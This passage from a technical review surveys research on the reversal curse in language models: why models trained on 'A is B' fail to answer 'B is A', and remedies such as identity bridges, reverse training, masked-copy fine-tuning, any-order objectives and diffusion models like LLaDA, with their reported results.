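Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. It was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names such as Sophia, and 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training and is known to favor a small nuclear norm. It was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, peaked at 55% at 0.30, and fell to 33% at 0.45. The theory would lead us to expect some dependence on weight decay, but it doesn't explain why the useful range is so narrow.

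### The copying shortcut

A model can answer "The wife of Alice's husband is?" by copying the name that follows "wife of", without using the marriage. On the test question, this shortcut produces the answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Llama learned the shortcut within a few training steps and gave that answer almost every time. The rate of this error dropped to about 10% within the first 200 steps and then slowly rose again. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap between 50% and 100% to competition between this shortcut and using the marriage.

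Reverse accuracy stayed at zero when the bridge was the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" instead of the one about her husband's wife, and the model named Bob as his own wife about 60% of the time. The plain data never contains the word "wife", and the model can answer every bridge question in it by copying.

The longer sentence gives the model something to generalize from because it presents "Alice's husband" as a person with two attributes, a name (Bob) and a wife (Alice). Bob has the same name, so the model can infer that he has the same wife. Ma and colleagues compare this to learning that people who live in Japan speak Japanese, then inferring the language of someone known only to live there.

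In the one-layer theory, however, the two wordings are equivalent, because the theory represents "the name of" by a vector exactly midway between "husband" and "wife". There is no particular reason to expect a pretrained model to do the same. So the theory suggested a remedy that works, but it did not predict which wording would fail.

### Is this learning without reverse data?

Ma and colleagues describe their method as the first to break the curse in left-to-right models without reversing the training data or changing the training method. Their claim is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' 0% result for sources that were never masked. That result suggests that the source has to be a prediction target, and Alice, the source in the bridge sentence, is one.

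But the two cases differ in the context the model predicts from. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that training must require the model to predict the source from the target and the relation. The bridge sentences never do this, because Bob's name does not appear in the sentence whose answer is Alice. Their 0% result can't show whether this stricter condition is necessary. In that test, the left-to-right model also computed a loss on the source, but the source was always in its context, so it could copy it. The source is in context in the bridge sentences too, yet they work about half the time.

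A practical test is whether someone could write the extra sentences without knowing who is married to whom. They could: the bridge for Alice needs only her name, and the bridge for Bob only his. To write "Bob's wife is Alice", one has to know the couple. The information about who belongs with whom therefore comes from the forward sentence alone, and in this sense the claim holds up. (The researchers kept each couple's sentences in the same training batch, but each batch held about ten couples, too many for this hint to explain 50% accuracy.)

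The method still requires someone to know that "wife" is the inverse of "husband" and to write a sentence for every person. This is easy for marriages but much harder for the varied statements in ordinary text.

### One entity with two representations

The gradient argument explains why a single sentence doesn't teach its own reversal, but not why a model that has seen thousands of other facts in both orders fails to learn the general rule. Wang and Sun (2025) propose in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that transformers do not connect, or "bind", the different representations they form of the same entity.

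Wang and Sun first removed names from the problem by giving each entity and each relation its own learnable vector, so the model didn't have to identify entities from their names. The training data contained facts about one group of entities in both directions and facts about another group in only one. Ordinary GPT-2-style transformers learned to reverse the one-way facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so it is 1 if the answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The figures are somewhat inflated because Wang and Sun report the best score on the test facts from any point in training.

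When each entity had a two-token name, like a first and last name, accuracy on reversals fell to 0.0%. Changing the depth of the network made no difference, nor did using the same vectors for tokens in the prompt and tokens in the output.

Wang and Sun suggest two reasons. One is inconsistency, which develops Grosse and colleagues' idea about layers: the lower layers form a representation of an entity that the model reads about, the upper layers form another when it is the answer, and training doesn't tie them together. The other is entanglement. A model builds its representation of a person from the tokens of their name, using weights that it also uses for everyone else. Let *a* and *b* be the representations of two people, and *α* and *β* the activations from which a layer builds them. If both people appear in a training step of size *η*, the representation of the first changes by

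$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term is the change that would reduce the loss *L* for this person. The second is interference from the other person, and it grows with the overlap between their activations. Two people called Daphne would interfere with each other just because they share a first name.

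To test the first idea, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts representations instead of words. Its design follows Yann LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture. A recognition module turns each name into a vector. A semantic module predicts the object's vector from the vectors for the subject and the relation. Training pushes this prediction closer to the recognition module's vector for the correct object than to its vectors for other entities in the batch. An entity therefore has the same kind of representation whether it is the subject or the object.

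This model could reverse facts, but less well as it got deeper. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.86 with one layer in each module and 0.23 with three recognition layers and eighteen semantic layers. Wang and Sun attribute the decline to entanglement, which should accumulate over layers. Consistent with this explanation, scores also fell when names shared tokens with more other names. When twenty entities shared each first or last name, some of the deeper models scored close to zero.

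Making the layers wider helped only a little. A memory layer, which gives nearly every name its own entry, helped much more with about as many weights. But ordinary transformers that predict words still failed when Wang and Sun added memory layers to them. Inconsistency therefore appears to be the main obstacle, with entanglement making things worse once a model has overcome it.

These models are far from usable as language models. The designers gave them the position of each entity's name, and the memory layer works only because every name in the data belongs to exactly one entity. Wang and Sun acknowledge both limitations.

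### Where the explanations disagree

Zhu, Huang and colleagues' analysis implies that a model will fail at reversal even if every entity is a single token, and their 24-layer network did fail. Wang and Sun's binding account implies that such a model can succeed if it sees enough facts in both orders, and their model did. The most obvious of several differences between the experiments is scale. Zhu, Huang and colleagues used 140 two-way pairs, while Wang and Sun used between 2,500 and 100,000 entities. Adding two-way pairs to the smaller experiment would directly test whether scale explains the different results. If the model still failed with tens of thousands of pairs, that would be strong evidence against the binding account.

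The accounts also differ on whether names matter. Entanglement predicts that similar names will be harder to reverse, while under the gradient argument there is no reason to expect longer or more similar names to be harder. Ma and colleagues' drop from nearly 100% to 10% may support Wang and Sun, or it may occur because a longer name gives a model more tokens to get right. Testing long names that share no tokens with one another would separate the effect of similarity from that of length.

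The identity bridge is compatible with both explanations. It follows from an analysis of gradient descent, but in the one-layer model it connects a name in the prompt with the same name as an answer, and Wang and Sun say that ordinary training leaves this connection out. They would expect a model that has truly overcome the curse to store a fact once and use it in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no sign of this in models that learned to reverse facts through masked training, which seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Ma and colleagues did not look inside their fine-tuned Llama for a shared representation, so it is unclear whether the bridge makes a real language model store a fact once or as two separate entries.

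## Changing the training text or the objective of left-to-right models

Unlike the identity bridge of Ma and colleagues, most remedies for the reversal curse train a model to produce the source given the target. Some add rewritten text to the training data, and others change which words the model predicts and which words it can use to predict them. The running example is "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer", where Cruise is the source and Pfeiffer is the target.

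### Reversing the text but not the names

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that a larger corpus won't solve the problem by supplying every fact in both orders. They appeal to Zipf's law, which implies that a large body of text mentions a few things very often and most things rarely; a fact that appears only once appears in only one order.

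If nine in ten sentences about a celebrity and a parent name the celebrity first, a pair mentioned in two sentences has an 18% chance of appearing in both orders, and a pair mentioned in ten has a 65% chance. A larger corpus adds sentences about known pairs, but it also adds new pairs that it mentions only once or twice. Facts about famous people can be rare too, because they may link a famous name to an obscure one, such as that of Cruise's mother.

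Golovneva and colleagues train on every passage twice, once as written and once reversed. The network still reads from left to right, and one network learns both versions. They compared several ways of reversing a passage:

| Version | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Original | Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Words reversed | Pfeiffer Lee Mary of son the is Cruise Tom |
| Words reversed, names intact | Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise |
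| Random segments reversed | Lee Pfeiffer / son of Mary / is the / Tom Cruise |

When the training text is reversed but names are kept intact, the model has to predict "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The researchers compare the reversed text to a second language. The model can identify the language from the word order, and they hypothesize that facts learned in one language will carry over to the other.

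Plain word reversal works badly for long names because it also reverses the order of the words within them. In a test with invented code names, it gave 95.8% accuracy on reverse questions for two-word names, 16.9% for three-word names and 2.0% for five-word names. Reversal that kept names intact gave 100% at every length, and so did reversal by random segments when the maximum segment length was at least the length of the name.

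The team also tested reversal on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, where ordinary training had failed. When reversal kept names intact, the model could recover a person's full name from all six attributes 99.0% of the time. It could almost never give the last name alone (0.3%), because the first name had always come before the last name in training. No kind of reversal let the model identify anyone from a birth date alone, because the name comes after all six facts in a reversed biography and the model learns to predict it from their combination.

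Reverse training also worked when Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on facts about fictional celebrities. For facts taught name first, accuracy at naming the person from the description rose from 0% to 89.7% when the reversal kept names intact, and to 99.0% when it kept random segments intact. For facts taught description first, the model had to produce a long description from the name. Keeping names intact raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 6.0%, because it still scrambled the descriptions, while keeping random segments of up to 25 tokens intact raised it to 70.0%.

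The pretraining results are much weaker. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them about real celebrities and their parents. Reverse training on one trillion tokens means processing two trillion, so they compared the reverse-trained model with two ordinary models. The data-matched model trained on the same text, and the compute-matched model used the same amount of computation to train on twice as much text.

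| Training | Text, in tokens | Tokens processed | Parent to celebrity | Celebrity to parent | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, data-matched | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.8% | 0.4% | 47.5 |
| Ordinary, compute-matched | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.9% | 1.6% | 49.4 |
| Reverse, names intact | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 3.6% | 0.8% | 47.6 |
| Reverse, random segments | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.6% | 1.2% | 48.8 |

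Given ten attempts at each question, the model reverse-trained with names intact identified the celebrity 10.4% of the time, against 3.9% for the compute-matched model. This is a clear improvement, but the paper's claim that the method "minimized the reversal curse on real-world knowledge" is too strong, because the models had barely learned the facts in either direction. Finding names in a trillion tokens also takes a lot of compute, so only 5% of the first model's reversed text kept names intact, and the rest was reversed word by word.

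When a developer has run out of new text, training on the existing text again in reverse slightly improves results on ordinary benchmarks. If unused text is still available, training on that instead gives better results on those benchmarks for the same amount of compute.

### Having a model write the reversals

Lampinen and colleagues add reversals in normal English. Models can reverse statements in their prompts, so before fine-tuning, they give a language model each training sentence and ask what follows from it. The prompt includes worked examples, such as inferring from "Engineering is simpler than science" that science is more complex. For the Cruise sentence, a suitable answer would be "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise". The researchers then fine-tune on both the original sentences and the inferences. In a second version, the prompt contains the entire training set, so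 the model can also draw conclusions from several documents combined.

On the fictional celebrities, this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from near zero to almost what it was with all the facts in the prompt. It also helped considerably with 100 nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The text already implied all the information in the inferences, but the extra computation turns that information into sentences that fine-tuning can use.

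Accuracy was higher when each sentence was a separate training example than when a fact and its rewordings shared one document. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns less from a rewording when it can predict it from the original next to it. Allen-Zhu and Li's repeated names probably failed for a similar reason.

The method can add only what a model can infer in context, and in-context accuracy fell substantially when the team replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. The worked examples also prompt the model to look for reversals, so someone has to know in advance that these are missing. Still, this is the most practical text-based remedy for a small set of new documents, because the added sentences are ordinary language and the training procedure stays the same.

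### Predicting words with both sides in view

The experiments in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* change the objective but not the training text. The cleanest comparison uses GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. After fine-tuning on the same name-first facts, the 2-billion-parameter version answered 0% of reverse questions correctly when trained to predict the next token and 88% when trained to fill in blanks. The 10-billion-parameter version scored 0% and 74%.

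Llama cannot fill in blanks this way, so the researchers developed a procedure called BICO, which removes the causal mask during fine-tuning and blanks out 15% of the tokens. The model might see "Tom [blank] is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and have to predict "Cruise". Llama has never had to use words to the right of the one it is predicting, so BICO presents a word three places to the right as if it were three places to the left. This may also help explain why the training carries over to normal questions, where the known name is on the left. Half of the training steps remain ordinary next-token prediction. Without them, the model tends to ramble after giving an answer. The causal mask is back in place when the model answers questions.

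BICO raised accuracy on reverse questions from 0% to 68.3% for the 7-billion-weight Llama and to 71.7% for the 13-billion-weight version, without hurting forward accuracy. It failed on facts taught with the description before the name. The correct description became more likely, but the model still rarely produced it. The researchers suspect that pretraining has taught the model that one person can have many descriptions. A simpler possibility is that a 15% mask rarely hides a whole description, so the model can guess the missing words from their neighbors without using the name.

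Kitouni and colleagues identify the fixed masking rate as a general weakness. Their own objective averages the loss over every order in which a model could predict the tokens. A text of two tokens has two orders, so the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln P(x_1)+\ln P(x_2\mid x_1)\big]-\tfrac12\big[\ln P(x_2)+\ln P(x_1\mid x_2)\big].$$

Left-to-right training leaves out the last term. Even a nine-token text has 362,880 possible orders, so in practice the researchers hide a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and train the model to restore them. Masked diffusion models learn in much the same way. For the Cruise sentence, one training step might show "[blank] [blank] is the [blank] of Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and another might hide everything except "son".

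If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, a mask covers all three tokens of a name about 0.3% of the time. If the rate varies uniformly between 0 and 100%, that share rises to 25%. In a test with pairs of short code names, fixed-rate masking gave about 20% accuracy in both directions, and the any-order objective gave 100% in both. Ordinary training scored 100% forward and 0% backward, even when the researchers added copies of the text with the tokens reversed.

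On biographies of 10,000 invented people, the any-order model named the person from the birth date alone 68% of the time. Models trained on Golovneva and colleagues' reversals scored about zero on this question, although with ten times as many people. The any-order model probably did better because random masking sometimes hides the other attributes too, which trains the model to use the birth date without them.

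A model could also do well on such tests by wrongly assuming that every relation works both ways. Kitouni and colleagues checked for this error with chains of three entities, in which B leads to C and A leads to B. A model trained on text reversed with names intact made the error in 44% of cases, because it could not tell reversed text from normal text. Adding markers around the reversed text eliminated the error, and the any-order model never made it.

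The gains were small on real text. When Kitouni and colleagues trained models with 100 million weights on Wikipedia passages, the any-order objective raised reverse accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered forward accuracy from 14% to 11%. This objective is harder than next-word prediction because it includes predicting distant words from a few scattered ones. On the biographies, reverse accuracy kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. Their model also has a separate component that reads in both directions, so it is not strictly left-to-right. They report consistent results when they used this design with the other objectives, which suggests that the design alone does not explain the improvement.

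### Restoring a passage from a masked copy

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, found a way to provide similar practice with the causal mask in place. They put a masked copy of the passage in the prompt, ask the model to restore it, and use the full passage as the correct answer:

| Part of the training example | Text | Loss? |
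|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Restore this text: [blank] [blank] is the [blank] of Mary Lee Pfeiffer | No |
| Answer | Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Yes |

When the model predicts "Tom", the masked copy to the left already contains Pfeiffer's name. Ordinary next-token prediction therefore trains the model to produce the source from the target. The masking rate varies between 5% and 95%, and the blanks change each time the passage appears.

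They tried this on fictional celebrities, 100 invented biographies and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. These are the results on reverse questions for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights:

| Fine-tuning | Facts taught name first | Facts taught description first | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary, with paraphrases in the same order | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
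| Reverse training, names intact | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| Masked copy | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |

Another Llama model and two Qwen models gave similar results. The figures are generous because they measure the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer, at the point in training with the best test score. But this applies to every row, and the differences are very large. On Wikipedia, paraphrases that also reordered the information raised the reverse score to 62.8%.

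Two further tests show that the masked copy is responsible for the gain. When Pan and colleagues replaced it with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. When they left it unmasked, the model could repeat it and learned nothing. The high score for descriptions also suggests that BICO's poor results on them do not reflect a general limit on what models can learn about people with many descriptions.

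Reverse training does far worse here than in Golovneva and colleagues' experiments, where it reached 89.7% on facts taught name first. Pan and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their reverse-trained Llama also answered only 11.3% of forward questions about facts taught description first, so it had barely learned those facts in either direction. They used no paraphrases in reverse training, although ordinary fine-tuning needed them to do well even on forward questions. The comparison shows that masked copies work better than reverse training when there are few examples, but it does not show that reverse training fails in general.

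A masked copy roughly doubles the length of each example. Computation per step rose from 92 to 199 trillion operations and peak memory from 38 to 51 gigabytes, although each step took only about a fifth longer. Pan and colleagues' fitted learning curves don't support their claim that the method makes up for this by converging more than twice as fast as the others. On Wikipedia, the masked model approached its final accuracy more slowly than the alternatives approached theirs, but that accuracy was much higher.

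### Which words the model has to predict

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested masked copies on other data and also trained models that see both sides of a blank. For the nonsense comparisons and the celebrities, they used BERT-Large (340 million weights) as the bidirectional model and Gemma 3 (4 billion) as the left-to-right model. For a synthetic set of three-token facts, they trained small models from scratch. The last column gives the result for models that never had to restore the source from a masked sentence.

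| Data | Bidirectional model | Left-to-right model with masked copy | Source never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

BERT and Gemma differ in size, design and pretraining as well as in objective, so the large differences between the two kinds of model on the last two sets are hard to interpret. The drop to 0% is easier to interpret because it happened on every set where the researchers could run the test.

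They also varied which of the three tokens they masked in the synthetic facts. The left-to-right model had some success in every setup where they sometimes masked the source, but the bidirectional model succeeded reliably only if they masked both the source and the target.

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a bidirectional model without masking the target, then tested whether it could produce the target in the forward direction. It scored 0%, even though the target had appeared in the same place in every training sentence. They point out that developers often fine-tune chatbots with a loss on the answers only. Information that appears only in users' questions may then influence the answers without the model learning to produce it.

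After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never answered "femp" when asked "glon are more dangerous than what?", so they had learned more than that the two names belong together.

Ordinary next-token training scored near zero on all of these sets. The result on the synthetic set seems to conflict with Wang and Sun's binding account. Every entity in that set was a single token, and 19,800 of the 20,000 facts appeared in both directions. Their account suggests that a model trained under these conditions should be able to reverse the other 200. The two experiments differ in scale and scoring, so they are not directly comparable, but multi-token names can't be the whole explanation.

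### One stored fact or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked in the feed-forward layers for signs that a model that answers in both directions stores each fact once rather than as two entries. For 20 facts, they recorded the activations just before the model answered a forward question and just before it answered the reverse, then measured the cosine distance between them. If both answers came from one shared representation, they expected a fact and its reverse to be closer together than unrelated facts. In the bidirectional model, the two remained far apart, about as far as unrelated facts.

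A fact and its reverse may have a regular relationship even if their activations are far apart. For example, adding the same vector might turn the activations for any fact into those for its reverse. To test for such a relationship, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the bidirectional model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs that shared a source.

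They conclude that both models behave as if they had stored two entries per fact. The results are consistent with that but are weak evidence for it. Just before answering, the model is about to output "Pfeiffer" in one case and "Cruise" in the other, so its activations should differ even if both answers come from the same stored fact. A linear classifier would also miss a more complicated relationship between the two cases, as the researchers acknowledge. The two tests also give conflicting results. Measured by distance, the left-to-right model groups facts by source more strongly, but the classifier results suggest that the bidirectional model does.

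The training data may also have encouraged the models to store each order as a separate entry. Besides the synthetic facts, 40% of the nonsense sentences and about half of the celebrity facts came with their reversals. These examples were meant to teach the models that the relations are reversible, but they also trained them directly to memorize each order separately. Masked copies still worked on Pan and colleagues' celebrity data, which contained no fact in both orders, so the behavior doesn't depend on such examples. Nobody has run the storage tests on a model trained without them.

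## Models that fill in masked words in any order

Pan and colleagues' masked copies train a left-to-right model partly on filling in blanks. A masked diffusion model is trained only on this task, and it also generates text by filling in blanks. A well-known example is LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights that Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025).

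### Training and generation

As in Kitouni and colleagues' any-order training, each step draws a masking rate *t* at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The network has no causal mask, so it sees the remaining words on both sides of each blank, and it predicts all the blanks at once. The loss covers only the blanks:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\ln P(x_i\mid\text{the unmasked tokens}).$$

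Dividing by *t* gives the masking rates roughly equal total weight. A ten-token sentence has about two blanks at a rate of 0.2, each with its loss multiplied by 5, and about eight blanks at a rate of 0.8, each with its loss multiplied by 1.25. The average loss is an upper bound on the negative log probability that the model assigns to the text, so reducing it serves the same purpose as ordinary training.

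To answer a question, LLaDA starts with a row of masks after the prompt. It predicts every masked token, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again, usually those with the lowest probability. With eight masks and four rounds, it keeps two more tokens each round, and it might keep "Cruise" before "Tom". The question still comes before the answer, so in a reverse question about Tom Cruise's mother, her name is on the left and the masks are on the right.

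### LLaDA's reversal results

Nie and colleagues took 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave each model one line and asked for the next or the previous one, with no extra training:

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA, 8 billion weights | 48.8% | 42.4% |

They conclude that LLaDA beats Qwen and GPT-4o "by a large margin" at giving the previous line of a poem. Its lead over Qwen is only about 22 poems, which could be chance, while its lead over GPT-4o is more convincing, at about 40. LLaDA's scores for previous and next lines are close mainly because it is much worse than the other two models at next lines. Still, it did at least as well as Qwen at previous lines after training on about an eighth as much text.

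Fine-tuning gives a fairer comparison, because both kinds of model then learn the same new facts from the same text. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on the documents they had used for Llama, without paraphrases. On reverse questions, LLaDA scored 91.3% for celebrities taught name first, 79.0% for those taught description first and 69.6% for the biographies. Llama scored at most 2.7% on any of these. On the Wikipedia articles, the scores were 77.8% and 28.2%. (These are again word-overlap scores from the best point in training.)

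Developers have since built much larger diffusion models, often by converting left-to-right ones. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, converted one with 100 billion weights. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a 25-billion-weight model made from Gemma 4. Inception believes its Mercury 2.5 is the largest diffusion language model ever trained (*Introducing Mercury 2.5*).

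Many of these models produce text in blocks from left to right but fill in the blanks within each block in any order. Bie and colleagues started with blocks of one token, which amounts to ordinary left-to-right generation, enlarged them in steps to 4,096 tokens, and then shrank them to around 32 for speed.

Small blocks could bring back part of the reversal curse. A model trained this way can't use text from later blocks, so if "Tom Cruise" is in one block and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is in the next, it never has to fill in his name from hers. The long middle phase with 4,096-token blocks may prevent this in LLaDA2.0. Researchers have studied reversal mainly in LLaDA and in Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model that, like LLaDA2.0, began as a left-to-right model.

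### Why practice with blanks is not a full explanation

The usual explanation for LLaDA's success is that random masking sometimes hides "Tom Cruise" and leaves "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" visible. But her name is then to the right of the blank, while in the reverse question it is to the left.

A network could learn to fill a blank from the words on its right and from the words on its left as two unrelated tasks. Suppose it kept a separate table of associations for each. Training on the original sentence would add "Pfeiffer, so Cruise" only to the table for words on the right. The network would fill in the training blanks perfectly and still fail the reverse question.

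Jeon and colleagues show why a transformer with a common type of position encoding does not behave like this. They analyze a masked model with one attention layer. The blank at position *i* gives each position *k* an attention weight α, and these weights add up to 1. The score for A as the missing word is

$$z_i(A)=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,Y_{A,x_k}.$$

If B is at position *j*, it contributes α<sub>i,j</sub> · Y<sub>A,B</sub>. The attention α<sub>i,j</sub> depends on B's position. Y<sub>A,B</sub> is the stored evidence, meaning how strongly the word B supports the answer A, and is the same wherever B appears.

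The separation comes from how most current models represent word order. To set the attention weights, a transformer compares a query vector from the blank with a key vector from each word. A separate value vector carries what the word contributes. RoPE, the most common encoding, rotates the queries and keys so that the result of the comparison depends on the distance between the blank and the word. ALiBi adds a distance term to the result, and neither method changes the value vector. Older models such as BERT add a position vector to each word at the input, so the word's contribution depends partly on where it is.

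### What one training step does to the reverse question

When training hides A in "[blank] is B", a gradient step raises Y<sub>A,B</sub> and lowers the evidence that B gives for every other word. The reverse question "B is [blank]" uses the same numbers. To find out whether the step helps there, Jeon and colleagues take the gradients of the two losses with respect to the evidence stored for B, and compute their inner product. Writing *p* for the probabilities at the training blank and *q* for those in the reverse question, it is

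$$\alpha^{\text{train}}\alpha^{\text{rev}}\Big[(1-p_A)(1-q_A)+\sum_{C\neq A}p_C\,q_C\Big]>0.$$

Every term is positive, so a small enough step on this stored evidence lowers both losses.

An example with the four names from the earlier toy model shows the size of the effect. Each name starts at 25%, and the model trains on "Alice's husband is Bob" with "Alice" masked. Suppose the blank puts 0.6 of its attention on Bob here, and 0.4 in the reverse question "Bob's wife is [blank]". Counting only the evidence from Bob, a training step of size 1 adds 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to his support for Alice and subtracts 0.15 from his support for each of the other names. The scores in the reverse question change by 0.4 times these amounts, which raises Alice from 25% to 30%, whereas she stayed at 25% in the left-to-right toy model. The reverse loss falls by 0.17, close to the 0.18 that the formula predicts.

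The stored evidence helps only if the model also attends to B when processing the reverse question. With ALiBi, moving B to the other side changes its attention score only by a fixed amount, so the scores in the two arrangements are perfectly correlated. Jeon and colleagues prove that with RoPE, the average correlation is at least 0.337 when B is the same distance away in both arrangements, up to 50 tokens. The proof assumes a particular statistical pattern in the queries and keys, which they call an idealization. In their trained models, one condition of this assumption held for only 55–57% of the components, although the attention scores were still strongly correlated.

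Other words in the prompt can also outvote B. A beats a competitor C only if

$$\alpha_{i,j}(Y_{A,B}-Y_{C,B})+\sum_{k\neq j}\alpha_{i,k}(Y_{A,x_k}-Y_{C,x_k})>0,$$

and the second term, which covers the rest of the prompt, may be negative. So the theory gives a reason for facts to carry over to the reverse question but doesn't predict how often they will.

### Changing only the position encoding

Jeon and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer models and strings of letters. Each string contained a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner and zeros as padding. In training the lowercase letter always came first, as in "d0D", and never second, as in "D0d". The reverse test showed the uppercase letter with a blank somewhere to its right. With strings of ten characters, the results were:

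| Model | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Masked, absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The three masked models had the same objective and data, so training on masked words can't explain why their reverse scores range from 11.5% to 99.8%. This is the strongest evidence for the theory. The models ranked in the same order on strings of twenty characters, scoring 27.8%, 55.7% and 99.5%. Absolute positions may allow some transfer because part of each value vector still comes from the word alone.

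The RoPE models failed on many reversed strings even though the uppercase letter always received more attention than any other position. Its typical share of attention was 0.59 at length 10, 0.83 at length 20 and 0.57 at length 30. Reverse accuracy rose and fell with that share, at 43.1%, 55.7% and 33.9%. Three lengths don't establish a trend, but one would expect this pattern if the remaining attention brings in competing evidence.

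Every reversal in this task is correct, so ALiBi's near-perfect score does not make it the better choice for language. The task doesn't test whether a model would wrongly reverse "Alice likes Bob". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they explain how a model can reuse evidence in a valid reversal, but not how it learns which reversals are valid.

### Checks on LLaDA and Dream

The same group fine-tuned five language models on facts stated in one order and tested them in the other. One set of facts was about parents and their children, and another, T-REx, covered more varied relations. These are the exact-match scores on reverse questions:

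| Model | Taught parent first | Taught child first | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 8 billion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream, 7 billion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Both Qwen models answered at least 89% of the forward questions, so they had learned the facts. Qwen3.5 is a reasoning-oriented model, but that did not help it. The parents and children are real people, so pretraining may have supplied some of the answers. That is less of a concern for Pan and colleagues' invented celebrities, on which LLaDA did even better.

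Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream may keep some directional bias from its left-to-right origins. This would fit its low score on T-REx, but Dream did slightly better than LLaDA on the family questions.

They also looked for signs of the mechanism while LLaDA was learning the family facts. The attention scores for the known name were positively correlated between the two arrangements, the gradients of the two losses pointed in similar directions, and the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily. Dream showed the same pattern more weakly. These findings are consistent with the theory, but the similar gradients and rising probability would also appear if training simply made all the names in the data more likely. Changing the position encoding in the one-layer models is a sharper test, and nobody has reported an equivalent for a large model.

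### Where diffusion models still fail

LLaDA missed about half of the family questions in that experiment, and it can do much worse. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained it on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B". They then fine-tuned it to answer "A's parent is whom?" and asked about the same pairs in four ways:

| Question | Given and asked for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
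| Who is A's parent? | A, asks for B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | A, asks for B | 24.5% |
| Whose parent is B? | B, asks for A | 24.9% |
| Who is B's child? | B, asks for A | 46.7% |

The reversal curse does not explain all of LLaDA's errors, because the wording of a question mattered at least as much as its direction. LLaDA did worse on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer and direction as the training statement, than on one of the reverse questions.

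LLaDA showed a much clearer reversal failure on a second set of facts, about companies and their chief executives. After training from company to executive, it correctly answered 83.7% of the forward questions and 77.8% of the reworded ones, but under 0.4% of the reverse questions. Training from executive to company produced the same failure in the opposite direction. He and colleagues attribute the failure to an imbalance in the data but did not test this explanation.

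The fine-tuning procedure may be part of the cause. It masked only the answer, so for 50 passes through the data the model was trained to produce the target from the source, never the source from the target. In the company experiment, this also meant that every answer was a person during training and a company during the test. With parents and children, the answer is a person in both directions.

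He et al. found another problem with names that span several tokens. LLaDA can fill in the parts of a name separately and produce a mixture, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". Broken names made up 27% of the errors they analyzed. Their remedy, DiffER, masks every name as a whole and adds 200 reversed facts and 200 exercises on inverse relations.

Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose only from 46.7% to 49.8%, and reverse accuracy for companies never exceeded 3.5%. The 200 reversed facts came from the same pairs that the researchers tested, so the gain partly reflects direct training on the answers. Masking whole names alone, which adds no reversed facts, gave 48.8%.

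### One stored fact or separate entries?

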